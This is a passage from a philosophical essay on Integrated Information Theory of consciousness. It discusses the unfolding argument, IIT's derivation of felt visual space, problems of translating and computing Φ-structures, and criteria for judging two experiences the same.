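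This reply works for part of the theory. Experimenters can change the connections in someone's brain and ask whether space looks different, and the answer could count against IIT. They can't do the same with a system and its unfolded twin, because the twin gives the same reports by construction. So experiments on ordinary brains can test the theory, but its claim about the twin has to be extrapolated from them.

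Premise 2 also assumes that only overt behavior can be evidence. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that IIT allows non-biological systems to be conscious if they have the right abstract network structure, which makes the theory look compatible with functionalism. Supporters of the unfolding argument describe function in less detail, so much of the dispute is about how much internal detail counts as part of what a system does.

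The argument also counts against structuralists who rely on representational geometry. Two networks can give the same outputs with very different internal distances, as with the classifier that kept its accuracy while its CKA scores changed. If identical behavior rules out differences in experience, it also rules out differences in experience due to geometry. These structuralists can avoid this conclusion only by tying the relevant distances to similarity judgments, which are themselves behavior.

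### Deriving the feel of space

The fullest attempt to match a felt structure with a causal one is by Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*. They chose space because people can examine its structure by introspection more easily than that of color or pain. On their analysis, the visual field consists of countless overlapping regions, which they call spots. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* lists four relations among them:

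- Reflexivity: every spot overlaps itself.
- Inclusion: spots contain smaller spots and lie within larger ones.
- Connection: a spot partly overlaps others.
- Fusion: connected spots combine into a larger spot that contains both and nothing else.

A row of three units, A, B and C, in which neighbors influence each other in both directions, shows how a grid could reproduce these relations. Six subsets are contiguous: A, B, C, AB, BC and ABC. Each is a distinction whose cause and effect concern its own units, which corresponds to reflexivity. AB includes A, while AB and BC connect at B and fuse into ABC. The remaining subset, AC, isn't a distinction, because separating A from C cuts no direct connection. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain that checking which subsets are contiguous gives the structure of such simple grids without any calculation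 of Φ. They consider this a notable achievement, since no other major theory has a comparable account of felt space.

Grasso, Hendren and Tononi restated the program in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (August 2026) as a "chemistry of experience", in which a few kinds of distinctions and relations combine into many kinds of content. The account of time uses moments where the account of space uses spots. A moment's cause and effect concern different units, which gives the moment a direction. The proposed substrate for time is a grid with one-way connections. Objects combine particular features with a general concept, as when a mark looks like an S, but this part of the account is still under development.

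The account of space makes testable predictions. Damage to part of the visual cortex should remove a region of felt space and also warp the space around it. A collaboration between supporters of rival theories is testing this prediction. Making neurons silent should also affect felt space differently from making them unable to fire.

I find the derivation more convincing as a description of extendedness than as an explanation of what is special about *visual* space. Stretches of a musical scale also include, overlap and fuse with one another. If neurons tuned to neighboring pitches formed an undirected grid, IIT would seem to imply that pitch feels extended the way a line does. An advocate of IIT could accept this and check whether we experience pitch that way, or predict that the brain has no such grid.

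A large grid of inactive logic gates raises a similar problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that its Φ grows without limit as gates are added. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid's supposed experience would be an empty space that never changes, so a high Φ shouldn't be taken to mean a rich mental life. This makes the implication less extreme, but they still attribute an experience to the grid.

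IIT explains much less about color, because people can't introspect parts within the redness of red. Grasso and colleagues therefore conjecture that each such quality corresponds to a "kernel", a structure produced by a small, densely connected group of neurons. They propose to study these neurons first and infer the structure of the experience from them.

### Translation, computation and mapping

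That reversal depends on knowing how to read a Φ-structure. A complete list of the distinctions and relations in the kernel for red would not specify that red is a color and not a smell. Kleiner reports that Chalmers calls this the Rosetta Stone Problem. IIT identifies the structure with the experience but supplies no general method for translating it into terms that describe experience. Haun and Tononi give a partial translation, in which a certain kind of distinction corresponds to a "spot". This was possible because they could describe felt space independently, which they can't do for red.

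A defender can reply that identity doesn't require translation, since water was H₂O before anyone could read a chemical formula. But chemists could check that identity by measuring water and its constituents separately. For color, the most obvious independent check is similarity judgments. Grasso and colleagues suggest using them, although they think these judgments describe a quality from outside.

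Computation is a more immediate obstacle. A system of *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and up to 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations among them. For ten units, that is 1,023 distinctions and about 10³⁰⁸ relations. Formulas can give the relations' total contribution without listing them all, but Grasso and colleagues acknowledge that finding the full structure still takes too much computation to be practical.

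Barrett and colleagues argue that the theory's quantities are not even well defined for real physical systems, so faster computers wouldn't be enough to calculate them. The formulas require the probability of the next state given the present state alone, but in the models researchers usually use, brain activity also depends on earlier states. The theory also requires a search over every way of dividing a system into units, states and time steps, which nobody has carried out for a real system. Researchers instead use proxies, such as the diversity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. Barrett and colleagues insist that these are not approximations, since no formula bounds their distance from Φ. We also can't use a proxy that yields one number to determine whether two people have the same Φ-structure.

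Kleiner instead considers how IIT maps the physical system to the experience. IIT's algorithm takes a description of neurons or other units and produces a Φ-structure, but it doesn't pair each unit with an element of experience in a way that preserves the relations among units. If experience must be related to its physical basis by a structure-preserving map, as many structuralists assume, IIT is false.

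One could reply that the Φ-structure is physical, and that the required map runs from it to experience. Kleiner objects that its quantities appear nowhere else in physical science, and that the requirement would be empty if anything a theory defines counted as physical. But Kleiner doesn't accept the requirement himself, because such maps don't explain the structure of experience. IIT at least gives a rule from which that structure is supposed to follow, so I don't think the objection should trouble anyone who isn't already committed to structural mirroring.

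### When two Φ-structures are the same

Comparing two Φ-structures raises most of the same problems as comparing two color spaces. Φ itself can't be the criterion of sameness, because it is a sum, and very different structures can have the same sum. Version 3.0 of the theory, from 2014, used a distance between cause-effect structures to measure how much cutting a system changed its structure. Version 4.0 uses the sum instead.

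A criterion of sameness would have to specify which features of two structures must match. Suppose each unit in the copying pair copies the other correctly only 90% of the time. The same two distinctions and two relations remain, but each component's number falls from 1 to 0.76, and Φ falls from 4 to about 3.05. The noisy pair has a different structure from the reliable one if the numbers must be equal, but the same structure if only the ratios, the rank order, or the pattern of overlaps must match.

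Ratios seem the natural choice for IIT, which already treats quantity and quality separately. A uniform drop in all the numbers would then mean less experience of the same kind. IIT's account of space relies mainly on the pattern of overlaps, which Barrett and colleagues say has the same topology as the overlaps among felt spots. But IIT's defenders also predict that changing the strength of connections can alter how far apart two places look. If the overlaps stay the same when this happens, topology can't be the whole criterion.

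The comparison also can't rely on labels, since two brains have no units in common. This makes symmetry a problem again. In each of its four possible states, the copying pair has two distinctions, each related only to itself. All four states are therefore the same experience if the comparison ignores both the identity of the units and the difference between on and off. But if the identity of the units counts, no two brains can ever have the same experience. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) notes that, in an earlier version of IIT, systems with different states and connections could produce the same structure, which suggests ignoring the identity of the units.

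Even then, exact matches between people would be rare. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) concludes that one person can convey meaning to another only approximately, because the internal organization of two complexes can hardly be identical. So IIT, like structuralism about color similarity, needs a tolerance for difference or a graded notion of sameness.

A distance between Φ-structures would also allow a direct comparison with quality spaces. Researchers could in principle compute the Φ-structure for a person seeing red, then for the same person seeing orange, and so on, and put the distances between these structures in a dissimilarity matrix. If that matrix matched the person's similarity judgments better than a matrix of distances between neural responses did, it would be evidence for IIT, provided the researchers hadn't chosen the distance measure to fit those judgments.
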